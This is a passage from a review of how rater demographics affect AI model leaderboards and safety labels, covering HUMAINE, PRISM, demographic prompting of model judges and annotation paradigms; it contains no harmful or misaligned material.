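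None of these studies had different groups of people judge the same responses from several models and then recalculated each model's safety score and rank. Such a test would not need an unusually large budget. If two groups of 100 people rated 80 responses per person, each group could rate every response from four models to 200 prompts ten times. That would take 16,000 ratings, about half as many as DIVE contains.

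## Do rankings of model quality change with who rates?

Public rankings of chatbots often start from votes between two answers to the same question. The standard way to turn these votes into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each chatbot one score and uses the same formula as a reward model, so the probability that chatbot A beats chatbot B depends only on the difference between their scores.

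Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. In each case the odds are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a score lead of about 0.41, so A leads C by about 0.81. The formula then predicts that A would beat C in 69% of votes, even if nobody has compared them. Software finds the scores that best fit all the votes and sorts the chatbots by score.

A single score per chatbot can't show when groups of voters have opposite preferences. If half the voters choose A over B 70% of the time and the other half choose B over A 70% of the time, the two chatbots tie. If the group that favors A made up 60% of the voters instead, A would win 54% of the votes and rank higher, even though neither group's preferences had changed.

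### Who votes on Arena

Arena's voters are whoever visits the website. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, which suggests that developers are overrepresented. The dislike of refusals that Movva and colleagues found among Arena voters may therefore not be typical of the public.

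Some of the votes are also weak evidence of quality. More than 1,000 prompts were greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner for 79% of them. On mathematics questions where two language models judged one answer right and the other wrong, voters chose the answer judged right 74% of the time.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports that win probabilities in Arena's overall ranking are often close to 0.53, partly because preferences differ between subpopulations. But the data don't identify voters, so nobody can tell whether two conflicting votes came from two people who disagree or from one inconsistent person, or check whether older and younger voters would rank the models differently.

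### How HUMAINE collected its votes

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a ranking that records who votes. All three authors work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research and sells custom evaluations of AI models, so it benefits if developers believe they need carefully selected raters. This is a reason to check how much of the reported difference between groups could be chance, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

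Petrova and colleagues compared 28 models in a study of 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They set recruitment targets for 22 groups, called strata. Each country had three age bands and four ethnic groups, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. The strata overlap, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 25 belongs to three of them.

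Participants chose their own topic and chatted with two unnamed models at once. Every message went to both models, and participants had to send at least three. They then picked the better model, or a tie, on five dimensions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the conversation went
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

This produced 119,890 judgments from about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one comparison per participant. A few prolific raters therefore can't have decided the result.

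### Ties and group adjustments

Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

Here η is A's advantage over B, and ν measures how readily people call a tie on that dimension. If equal models tie in 10% of comparisons, ν is about 0.22. With an advantage of 0.2, A then wins 54% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 36%. If equal models tie in 65% of comparisons, A wins only 21% and loses 14% with the same advantage, so detecting it takes many more votes.

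The advantage η is the difference between the two models' general scores plus adjustments for the rater's age band, ethnic group and political affiliation. For example, a model that appeals to young people gets a positive adjustment for the youngest band.

The method estimates all these adjustments together and pulls them towards zero, more or less strongly depending on the data. This technique is called partial pooling. For example, the age adjustments stay large if preferences differ consistently between age bands, but shrink to almost nothing if there is little difference. This protects the ranking from small groups with erratic votes.

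### Reweighting to the population

The strata had similar numbers of comparisons, so a plain average over them wouldn't represent the population. Post-stratification corrects for this by weighting each stratum's result by its share of the population.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons among White raters in Britain and 45% in each of three other ethnic groups. If all four groups count equally, its average is 49%, and it looks slightly worse than its rivals. If each group counts in proportion to its population, and White people make up 80% of the total, its average is 57%. The second figure better estimates what the country as a whole prefers, but it mostly reflects the majority's preference, so readers still need the separate group results.

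Reweighting can't correct for traits that the weights leave out. People over 55 who take paid online studies are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age, and giving them more weight doesn't make them more typical. HUMAINE also has no strata for gender or education. Neither country's census asks about party affiliation, so weights for politics must come from another source.

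### What changed between groups and between questions

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by how far each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

The main example is Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral. Among people under 35, it ranked first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom. Among people over 55, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older raters than with younger ones, and ranked first among older raters in both countries.

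Models' ranks also depended on which dimension people rated. Magistral came second for how smoothly the conversation went but twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. Grok 3 came second for task performance and eighth for communication style. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five dimensions in the paper's results, but according to the discussion section, a DeepSeek model led on communication style.

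On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when raters chose an overall winner. The models may have been about equally safe, but most conversations gave them little opportunity to behave badly. More than 70% were requests for information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking. HUMAINE therefore can't show whether different groups would rank models differently for safety. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing this with conversations designed for the purpose.

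### How much of the shift is chance?

When models are nearly tied, their ranks change from one sample to the next even if all groups have the same preferences. If ten models are equally good, their order within each group is random, and a model's rank will differ between two groups by 3.3 places on average. Petrova and colleagues say that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, so some shifting of this kind is likely.

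Each group also has few votes per model. The groups contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons each, so an average model appeared in about 130 to 190 comparisons per group. With 160 comparisons, a model that truly wins half the time could easily show a win rate between 42% and 58%. Partial pooling reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

The paper doesn't report how far ranks would shift by chance if the groups had identical preferences. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell how much of the 2.8-place shift reflects a real difference. Shuffling the participants' demographic profiles and recalculating the ranks many times would provide the baseline, much as Prabhakaran and colleagues did for agreement in DICES. The HUMAINE votes are public, so outsiders could do this.

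The shifts for politics and ethnicity give a rough baseline for chance. Strata for age, politics and ethnicity were similar in size, so chance alone should have produced similar shifts for each. The shift for age was about twice as large as the other two, which suggests a real effect. But some of the extra shift could be noise, because the method shrinks the age adjustments less when it finds real differences between age bands, and less shrinkage lets more noise through.

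The Magistral example adds some support, because the model did worse with older raters in two countries with separate participants. But Petrova and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it probably overstates the typical difference.

The evidence for politics and ethnicity is weaker. When Prolific announced *HUMAINE*, with 27 models and 21,352 sets of votes, ethnicity caused more disagreement than politics, but in the later paper politics caused more. The announcement also describes the differences between groups as too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

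### Combinations of traits

The method has no interaction terms, so it assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. A model that only young Black raters liked would get a small boost among young raters and another among Black raters, and the ranking would not show that only raters in both groups liked it.

To test this assumption, Petrova and colleagues compared the tie rate for each combination of two traits with the rate predicted from the traits' separate effects. Deviations from the predicted rates accounted for 7% to 41% of the variation between groups in the United States and 29% to 50% in the United Kingdom. These shares are large, but the variation itself is small, since the largest deviation in the United States was two percentage points.

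The largest deviation in the United Kingdom was 8.5 points, but some combinations there had very little data. For example, there were only 26 observations from Black supporters of the Reform UK party, and in a sample that small, a tie rate near 10% typically varies by about six points through chance. The check also measures only how often people called a tie. Two groups could have the same tie rate and prefer opposite models, so the check can't show whether intersectional groups would rank the models differently.

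Splitting raters by even one trait can leave too few votes to rank every model. When *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* reanalysed HUMAINE votes by ethnic and political group, it kept only 15 of 33 models so that each group had enough connected comparisons.

 The smallest ethnic group in that 2026 reanalysis had 1,392 votes, compared with 14,266 for the largest.

### Newer models on the leaderboard

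HUMAINE continues as a public leaderboard. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models with data up to June 2026. By then, Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen to fifth place, behind three newer Google models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The report describes a consistent difference between countries. DeepSeek models and the largest Qwen model ranked three to four places higher in the United States, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the United Kingdom. Prolific's explanation is that American raters tend to prefer substance and British raters tend to prefer style.

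Yet the same report finds that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. Prolific argues that small individual preferences add up over thousands of votes and can move a model several places when its neighbours are almost tied. The 1% figure should be interpreted carefully, because the supporting data concern how people reach a verdict and how much they write in comments, not which model they choose.

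A later update, *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026), shows how small the gaps between neighbouring models are. Terra, a new OpenAI model, entered in 27th place out of 54, and Claude Fable 5, in fourth place, beat it in only six of ten comparisons. If the 23 places between them were evenly spaced, each model would beat the one directly below it about 50.4% of the time, and detecting such a lead reliably would take roughly 100,000 direct votes. A shift of three or four places would mean a change of only about 1.5 percentage points in a model's win rate.

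Bhatia says that about 1,100 comparisons are enough to place a new model in a tier but not to determine its exact rank. In the original study, a model's rank within one stratum was based on about a seventh as many comparisons. The leaderboard now groups models into statistical tiers, and auditors who compare demographic groups should do the same or report win rates with margins of error.

### PRISM and the choice of topic

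A group may also rank models differently because its members ask about different things. An earlier study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), allows a closer look at this. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included US and UK samples designed to match the census. In late 2023, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

Each participant was asked to hold two conversations on any topic they chose, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a sliding scale, then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model.

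People with different backgrounds chose somewhat different topics. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from other regions. About 11% of the tested links between traits and topics were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

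Topics in turn affected the ranking. The open model Zephyr 7B did very well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. If one group raises more controversial subjects, Zephyr will rank higher in that group even if everyone prefers the same kinds of answers.

Kirk and colleagues therefore ranked the models using equal numbers of each conversation type per person, and differences between regions remained. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. These are the largest of many changes, and the topics people discussed could still differ within each conversation type. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the leading models' scores varied considerably between samples, so some of the regional changes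 are probably due to chance.

Comparing people who asked the same question gives better evidence that tastes differ. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings still differed between people when the question was the same. This shows that individuals disagree, but samples this small can't show how much of the disagreement is between groups, such as religious and non-religious people.

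HUMAINE has the same weakness, because its participants also chose their own topics and its ranking doesn't adjust for topic. If younger people asked for more creative writing and older people for more health advice, some of the age difference in rankings would come from the models' strengths in those subjects. This matters to an auditor who wants to know whether two groups judge the same answers differently, but it may not matter to someone choosing a chatbot for older users, since those users will bring their own topics.

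### Letting one group choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one set of people picks a model that everyone must use. They drew random panels from the American and British samples, selected the model each panel rated highest on average, and measured how much the wider population, and groups within it, liked that model.

Panels of 10 or 20 people were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that the population rated poorly. In the American sample, panels of 100 men also tended to choose worse models for the population than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 White people chose slightly better models than mixed panels for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't White, a difference that a population-wide average would have hidden.

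When the most popular model in the American sample appeared among four answers, participants rated it highest 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but still less than half.

### Leaderboards that users can reweight

Jung and colleagues propose letting people build their own ranking by choosing which kinds of prompt count. They sorted the Arena prompts into 400 narrow topics within 53 broader categories. In their interface, a user selects categories, gives some of them more weight, and sees the ranking change. The calculation resembles post-stratification, but it weights topics instead of groups of people.

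Model rankings can change a great deal with the choice of topics. The ranking for data processing and analysis had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking, and three Claude models were in its top five although none made the overall top 20. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, rose from 19th overall to first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Narrow categories have fewer votes, so some of the smaller changes will be noise.

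Ten people with experience of AI tried the interface in 45-minute sessions. One, who had considered Claude Opus the best model, found that Gemini Pro did better on the chosen topics. Another saw a 100% win rate for Kimi in a mathematics category and ignored it because it came from too few votes. The study shows that people could use the tool sensibly, but it didn't test whether they ended up with better models. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow goals or their organisation's biases.

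Reweighting the prompts doesn't change who voted. A teacher who selects school subjects sees how Arena's visitors judged answers about those subjects, which may differ from how pupils would judge them. A user who wants to choose both the topics and the raters needs data that record both. HUMAINE does, but it is too small for many such combinations. Health was its most common subject, at about 13% of conversations. If people over 55 in one country asked about health at the average rate, their ranking for health questions would rest on about 20 comparisons per model.

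## Can a language model stand in for raters from different groups?

Many safety labels and quality scores now come from a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, as in Aegis2.0 and Pluralis. Such a judge replaces a pool of people with a single rater that labels every item. Strict and lenient people in a pool partly offset each other, but no other rater offsets the judge's strictness or leniency, so an auditor has to examine the judge as well as the people.

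Researchers test this in two ways. They can prompt the model without saying whom to represent and check which group's labels its own most resemble. Or they can use demographic prompting, which adds a demographic profile to the prompt. For example, they might tell the model that it is a Black woman and check whether its labels move closer to those of Black women. If demographic prompting worked, a developer could get a separate score for every rater group without recruiting anyone.

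### Comparing a judge with a group

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) ran both tests on 23 models that anyone can download. They used POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings and another dataset's ratings of how intimate tweets are, a total of 43,402 ratings by 971 people. They left out groups with too few raters, including Hispanic and non-binary people. Eleven models were base models, which only continue a text, and 12 were instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them further to follow requests.

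The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to each of the five possible ratings with the distribution of a group's ratings. Their similarity measure depends on how much probability would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions sit at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when they match perfectly.

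In one example, four men and four women rated how offensive they found a comment about laws on what women can do with their bodies. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3. Two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups average 2.5, so comparing averages would miss the difference. Without a profile, Llama 3.1 70B favoured ratings of 3 and 4, and its similarity was 0.76 with the men and 0.64 with the women. With a man's profile, its similarity with the men rose to 0.91. With a woman's profile, its similarity with the women rose only to 0.67, because the model put 84% of the probability on 1 ("not offensive at all") and almost none on 3 or 5, the ratings the other two women chose.

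### Whom the judges match by default

When given no profile, the models generally produced ratings closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Similarity was higher for White than for Black raters, by an average of 0.047 among the instruction-tuned models and 0.089 among the base models. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability one step on the five-point scale. Similarity hardly differed between men and women.

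The size of these gaps depends partly on how many raters each group had. Many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, and a single rating is harder to match than a spread of several. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, most of the base models' gap disappeared. The instruction-tuned models' gap also shrank, but all 12 still matched White raters better, so the direction of their gap is more certain than its size.

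Which education group the models were closest to also depended on the task. All 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to college graduates on politeness, but on offensiveness, nine were closest to people with at most a high-school education.

### What a demographic profile changes

Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the instruction-tuned models, which developers normally use as judges, it improved the match for five, made no difference for two and worsened it for five, so the average effect was close to zero.

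This average combines slight gains in similarity for men and White raters with losses for women, Asian raters and Black raters. The largest loss was 0.033, for Black raters. Most of the loss came from the offensiveness task, where the profile lowered similarity to women's ratings by 0.035, to Black raters' by 0.074 and to Black women's by 0.087.

Part of this loss may come from a general error in the judge rather than a stereotype. Suppose all raters average 2.2 on a set of comments, Black raters average 2.4, and the judge gives 2.6 without a profile. If adding a profile raised the judge's ratings by 0.2, the actual difference between Black raters and all raters, they would reach 2.8 and be twice as far from the Black raters' average. The instruction-tuned models tended to move further from people's ratings of offensiveness when a profile raised their scores.

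Subtracting one profile's effect from another's cancels this general error. The table shows these differences in points on the five-point scale, calculated from the published averages for the instruction-tuned models.

| Task | Black minus White, real raters | Black minus White, profiles | Women minus men, real raters | Women minus men, profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.28 | +0.42 | −0.01 | +0.17 |
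| Intimacy | +0.17 | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Politeness | +0.12 | −0.19 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

In the profiles' ratings, the gap between Black and White raters was close to the real one on intimacy, 50% larger on offensiveness and reversed on politeness. The profiles' ratings also showed a gender gap on offensiveness that the real raters' didn't. The gaps between real raters are uncertain too, since the groups were small. But a developer with only the profiles' ratings couldn't have known which gaps were accurate without collecting the human ratings that profiles are supposed to replace.

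The small gains for White raters and men depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the model describes its own identity, adding a profile lowered the instruction-tuned models' similarity to all 16 groups. The loss for Black raters appeared with both wordings. Larger models matched people better overall, but adding a profile worked no better with them than with smaller models.

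### A study that found no consistent lean

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets, without giving the models demographic profiles, and checked whether each label exactly matched each human annotator's. They then used a regression to estimate how the chance of a match varied with the annotator's gender, race and education.

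The reported results are probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55. These appear to be regression coefficients converted to a scale on which 0.50 means that a model agrees equally often with both groups. If so, the most extreme value, 0.55, would correspond to a model that matches 55% of one group's labels and 50% of the other's. The models agreed more with White raters on POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings, but less with them on toxicity ratings from the NLPositionality dataset. How much people disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement far better than any demographic trait did.

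The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both used POPQUORN and found that models tended to agree more with White raters, and to match college graduates better on politeness and worse on offensiveness. The contrary result on race comes from NLPositionality, which Occhipinti and colleagues did not use. NLPositionality's raters were volunteers on an opt-in website, and 72% of those who gave their race were not White, whereas POPQUORN used a representative sample. The people in each racial category may therefore be quite different in the two datasets.

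The scoring method and the grouping of raters matter too. When a rater chose 3, an exact-match score penalises a model equally for answering 4 or 5, while the similarity measure penalises 5 more. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-White raters into one group. On politeness, half of the instruction-tuned models in the later study were closest to Asian raters, so combining Asian and Black raters could hide a poor match with Black raters.

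Differences between the models probably explain less, because the three models Brown and colleagues tested usually leaned the same way within a dataset. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. The small average gaps reasonably support that conclusion, but averages over whole datasets can't rule out a large mismatch on the few items where a group's views differ most.

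### Judgments of what is reasonable

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, found a similar lean in a different kind of judgment. They asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities that the law often leaves to a standard of reasonableness, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The models and about half of the people gave the reasonable amount, and the rest of the people gave the ideal amount.

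Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, White people, people over 45 and people with a bachelor's degree. The gaps ranged from 0.10 standard deviations for gender to 0.25 for education. A gap of 0.25 means that a simulated respondent from the more educated group would be closer to the models' answers than one from the less educated group about 57% of the time.

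The tiny p-values are weak evidence that another sample of people would show the same lean. Patel and colleagues calculated them from simulated respondents, created by recombining real people's answers. The published statistics imply roughly 10,000 simulated respondents per group, and simulating more would lower the p-values without adding any evidence. The real groups differed significantly on only three of the 25 questions.

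The models differed more clearly from people in general. The median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. The models' answers were also much more uniform on most questions. For example, almost all of them gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. Running a judge 100 times therefore can't replace asking 100 people, and the spread of its answers can't show how much people within a group disagree.

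### A small model as a rater of images

Rastogi and colleagues tested demographic prompting on the images in DIVE. They used a small version of Google's Gemma, with four billion parameters, and gave it a profile for each of DIVE's 30 intersectional groups. They used Kendall's tau to compare the model's ranking of the images with the matching group's ranking. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

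The average correlation (tau) was 0.024 without a profile and 0.23 with one. Adding examples of ratings to the prompt made no difference. Without ties, a tau of 0.23 would mean that the model and the group ordered about 62% of image pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers call the model's ability to simulate human ratings low.

Even the improvement may have little to do with demographics. The published prompt with a profile defines 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, but the prompt without a profile doesn't define either end of its 0-to-4 scale. If the model sometimes treated 4 as the safest score, its ratings would barely correlate with anyone's, and defining the scale would fix that without any profile. A fair comparison would define the scale in both prompts. It would also test whether the model's ratings with a Black woman's profile match Black women's ratings better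 than White men's.

### Profiles in opinion surveys

The best results for demographic profiles come from a different task, estimating how a whole country would answer a survey question. In *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model writes several viewpoints for each demographic group, predicts an answer for each and averages the predictions. Depending on the model and the questions, the estimates were 8% to 26% closer to real survey results than those from an earlier method that combines models trained on different communities' texts.

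Giving every simulated group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population. If the simulated groups were accurate, population weights should have worked better. However, those weights were rough, because Wu and colleagues had to assume that traits such as religion and education are unrelated. Some of the gain may therefore come from averaging many varied answers rather than from simulating each group accurately. Even a good national estimate doesn't show that a profile can predict how a group would label a particular comment.

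### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these comparisons gives a rule for deciding when a judge is good enough to replace people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one. For labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", it works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the judge's score is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the judge. The absent person gets a score in the same way.
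3. The researcher counts how often the judge's score is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
4. Because human labels cost more, the researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's percentage. Calderon and colleagues use 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. The judge beats the person if its percentage is significantly higher than what remains.
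5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results also varied within datasets. In the one on chatbots' emotional support for queer young people, all the models judged sensitivity well, but on four of the ten aspects that raters assessed, no model passed.

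### Passing with the pool but failing a group

Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under this scoring rule gives the majority label on every item. A judge can therefore get a perfect result without ever giving the label that a minority of raters chose.

Suppose nine raters from group A and three from group B label 100 comments. All 12 agree on 80 of them. The other 20 are jokes about group B, which the group A raters call safe and the group B raters call unsafe. The judge always gives the majority label. The table shows the results with an allowance of 10 points.

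| Raters in the test | Person set aside | Judge at least as good | Person at least as good | Does the judge beat the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | From group A | 100% | 100% | Yes, because of the allowance |
| All 12 | From group B | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| Group B only | From group B | 80% | 100% | No |

The judge outperforms all 12 people in the pooled test, including the three it always disagrees with about the jokes. When the test is run only within group B, the same judge labels outperform nobody's.

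*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor to the test, acknowledges this problem and suggests running the new version separately within each group. The new version also works when different people label different items, as in many crowdsourced datasets. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the replacement reliably lowers agreement by no more than a small margin. With the default margin, disagreement may rise by at most 10%, so an alpha of 0.40 could fall to 0.34.

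In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each judge used the best of five prompting methods. The second figure may be too high, because picking the best of five after seeing the results makes a pass by chance more likely.

Testing each group separately requires labels from every group. With three labels per item from each group, testing five ethnic groups on 100 items would require 1,500 ratings, preferably from many different people. Omar and colleagues also recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. In D3code, agreement was below 0.15 in all eight regions. The test is therefore least informative on the contested material where a judge is most likely to misrepresent a group.

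### Where a model judge can be used

Using a language model to flag items for human review is sensible, because people still decide the label and a false alarm takes only some of their time. Demographic profiles may help here even if they are inaccurate. If an answer's scores differ widely between the profiles for two groups, a developer has a reason to show it to real raters from both groups. But none of these studies tested that approach, and a judge can miss harms, as the one in Pluralis often did. Reviewers should therefore also see a random sample of the items the judge did not flag.

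A judge can also extend a smaller set of human ratings. Suppose it labels 30% of 5,000 responses unsafe. On a random 400 of these, it labels 28% unsafe and Black raters label 36% unsafe. Adding the eight-point difference to the judge's overall rate gives an estimate of 38% for Black raters. The estimate still depends on how many Black raters took part. If the judge's labels track theirs as poorly as Gemma's tracked the groups in DIVE, the judge's other 4,600 labels add little or nothing to the estimate's precision.

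The evidence doesn't support reporting the answers of a model prompted with a demographic profile as a group's opinion, or using such answers instead of recruiting people from that group. Even if a group average is accurate, treating it as one member's view would be the ecological fallacy again. A model judge that passes a test against human labels within every relevant group can reasonably label similar items with the same prompt. The judges in the demographic studies were mostly smaller or older than today's strongest models, so a developer who switches to a newer model has to test it again against labels from people in those groups.

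## When groups disagree, whose judgment should an evaluation use?

Measuring a disagreement between rater groups doesn't settle which label an evaluation should use. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's joke about an ethnic minority. Of the 80 raters outside the minority, 24 (30%) call the joke unsafe. Of the 20 minority raters, 16 (80%) do. Two auditors could accept these numbers and still label the joke differently, because they disagree about whose objections should count. Whose judgment to use depends partly on what the researchers asked the raters to do.

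### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one written rule, whether or not they agree with it. If their labels differ, someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the developer should fix the problem. In descriptive labelling, raters report their own views, so two people can disagree without either making a mistake, and their disagreement is part of the data.

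To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The other two decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and one with only a short definition. The table reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and is similar to Krippendorff's alpha.

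| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not increase agreement, so telling raters to apply a standard makes their labels prescriptive only if the standard is detailed. The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can follow a detailed rule, but they could follow a bad rule just as consistently.

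Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general. They object to datasets that follow neither properly, and the Helpful and Harmless dataset is one of these. Bai and colleagues let raters interpret "harmless" for themselves, but developers then trained models on the labels as if they expressed a single standard.

### The case for each in a safety evaluation

Some safety questions have factual answers that most raters don't know, such as whether a recipe for a toxic gas would work or whether an e-cigarette is legal in Singapore. Trained people applying a written rule will answer these better than a poll. A company also needs to know whether its model follows company policy, and only labels that apply the policy can show that. Finally, a reader who finds a written rule too lax about ethnic jokes can challenge the specific sentence at fault, which isn't possible with a majority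 vote.

But somebody has to write the rule, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this process can disregard minority views if marginalised people take no part in it. No rule covers every case, so raters use their own judgment where the rule has gaps.

Experts can disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) compares three experts who scored chatbot responses about mental health from 1 to 5. On professional boundaries and ethical disclaimers, one expert gave 332 of 360 responses a 2. Another expert gave 170 of the responses a 4, and the first expert gave 163 of those a 2. The paper interprets the low scores as a consistent standard, but the expert may also have stopped looking for differences between responses. In either case, averaging the 2 and the 4 would give those responses a 3, a score neither expert gave them.

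The best argument for descriptive labelling is that with insults and stereotypes, people's reactions are a large part of the harm. If most members of a minority find a joke demeaning, a guideline that classifies it as harmless is incomplete, and asking them is the most direct way to find out. Descriptive labelling also lets a developer who has each annotator's opinion apply any aggregation rule later, whereas nobody can recover those opinions from labels that follow a written policy.

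Descriptive labelling is expensive because it needs many raters per item. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite used 641 raters for only 15 items. A developer can reduce the cost by surveying opinions on a few hundred contested answers, writing a policy that takes account of those opinions, and having trained raters apply the policy to thousands more answers.

### Error, unclear policy and differing values

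Before weighing the groups' opinions, an auditor has to check that the disagreement really is one of opinion. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers and identified five sources of bad or conflicting labels:

- The rater didn't follow the instructions.
- The instructions are incomplete.
- The item itself contains too little information.
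- The label depends on personal values or beliefs.
- The wrong kind of rater gave it, such as a language model in a survey of human preferences.

Retraining raters helps with the first problem but not the others. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as rater error and refused to pay many raters, though the task itself was probably unclear.

Asking an annotator the same question again helps to tell carelessness from a stable view, but researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that did so, out of more than 80,000 in the field's main archive. Repeating the question can still miss errors, because someone who misread the instructions the first time may well misread them the same way again.

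Changes in disagreement over time also provide clues to its cause. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), raters labelled political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. They confused "negative" with "neutral" in every batch, which the paper attributes to the indirect way Setswana speakers express criticism. In later batches, confusion grew between all the labels at once, a sign that some raters were labelling without paying attention.

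Developers can also fix unclear rules before the main work starts. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 trial items to find gaps in its guidelines, revised them and then collected five labels per item. All five raters chose different labels on only about 1% of items, which the paper takes as evidence that the remaining disagreement doesn't come from unclear rules. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time. Clearer wording can't help if the categories overlap. In that case, according to *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), developers have to redesign the categories or keep several perspectives.

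Statistics alone can't always identify the source of disagreement, because the result depends on what counts as a correct label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses labelling errors against two standards. When the consensus label counted as correct, ambiguous items were roughly nine times more likely to have wrong labels, though the paper derived its measure of ambiguity from the labels themselves. When each rater's self-evaluation was the standard, disagreement mainly reflected stable differences between raters.

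### Inferring a rater's policy from their labels

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to sort disagreements without asking raters for explanations. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists safety-related concepts found in a dataset, such as "ammunition", and software merges similar ones. One dataset produced 483 concepts.
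2. Software records which concepts each text contains, without judging whether they are harmful.
3. A simple model learns which concepts, or combinations of concepts, lead a particular rater to say "unsafe". It predicts "safe" unless it finds evidence of harm.
4. The researchers compare the rules learned for different raters or groups.

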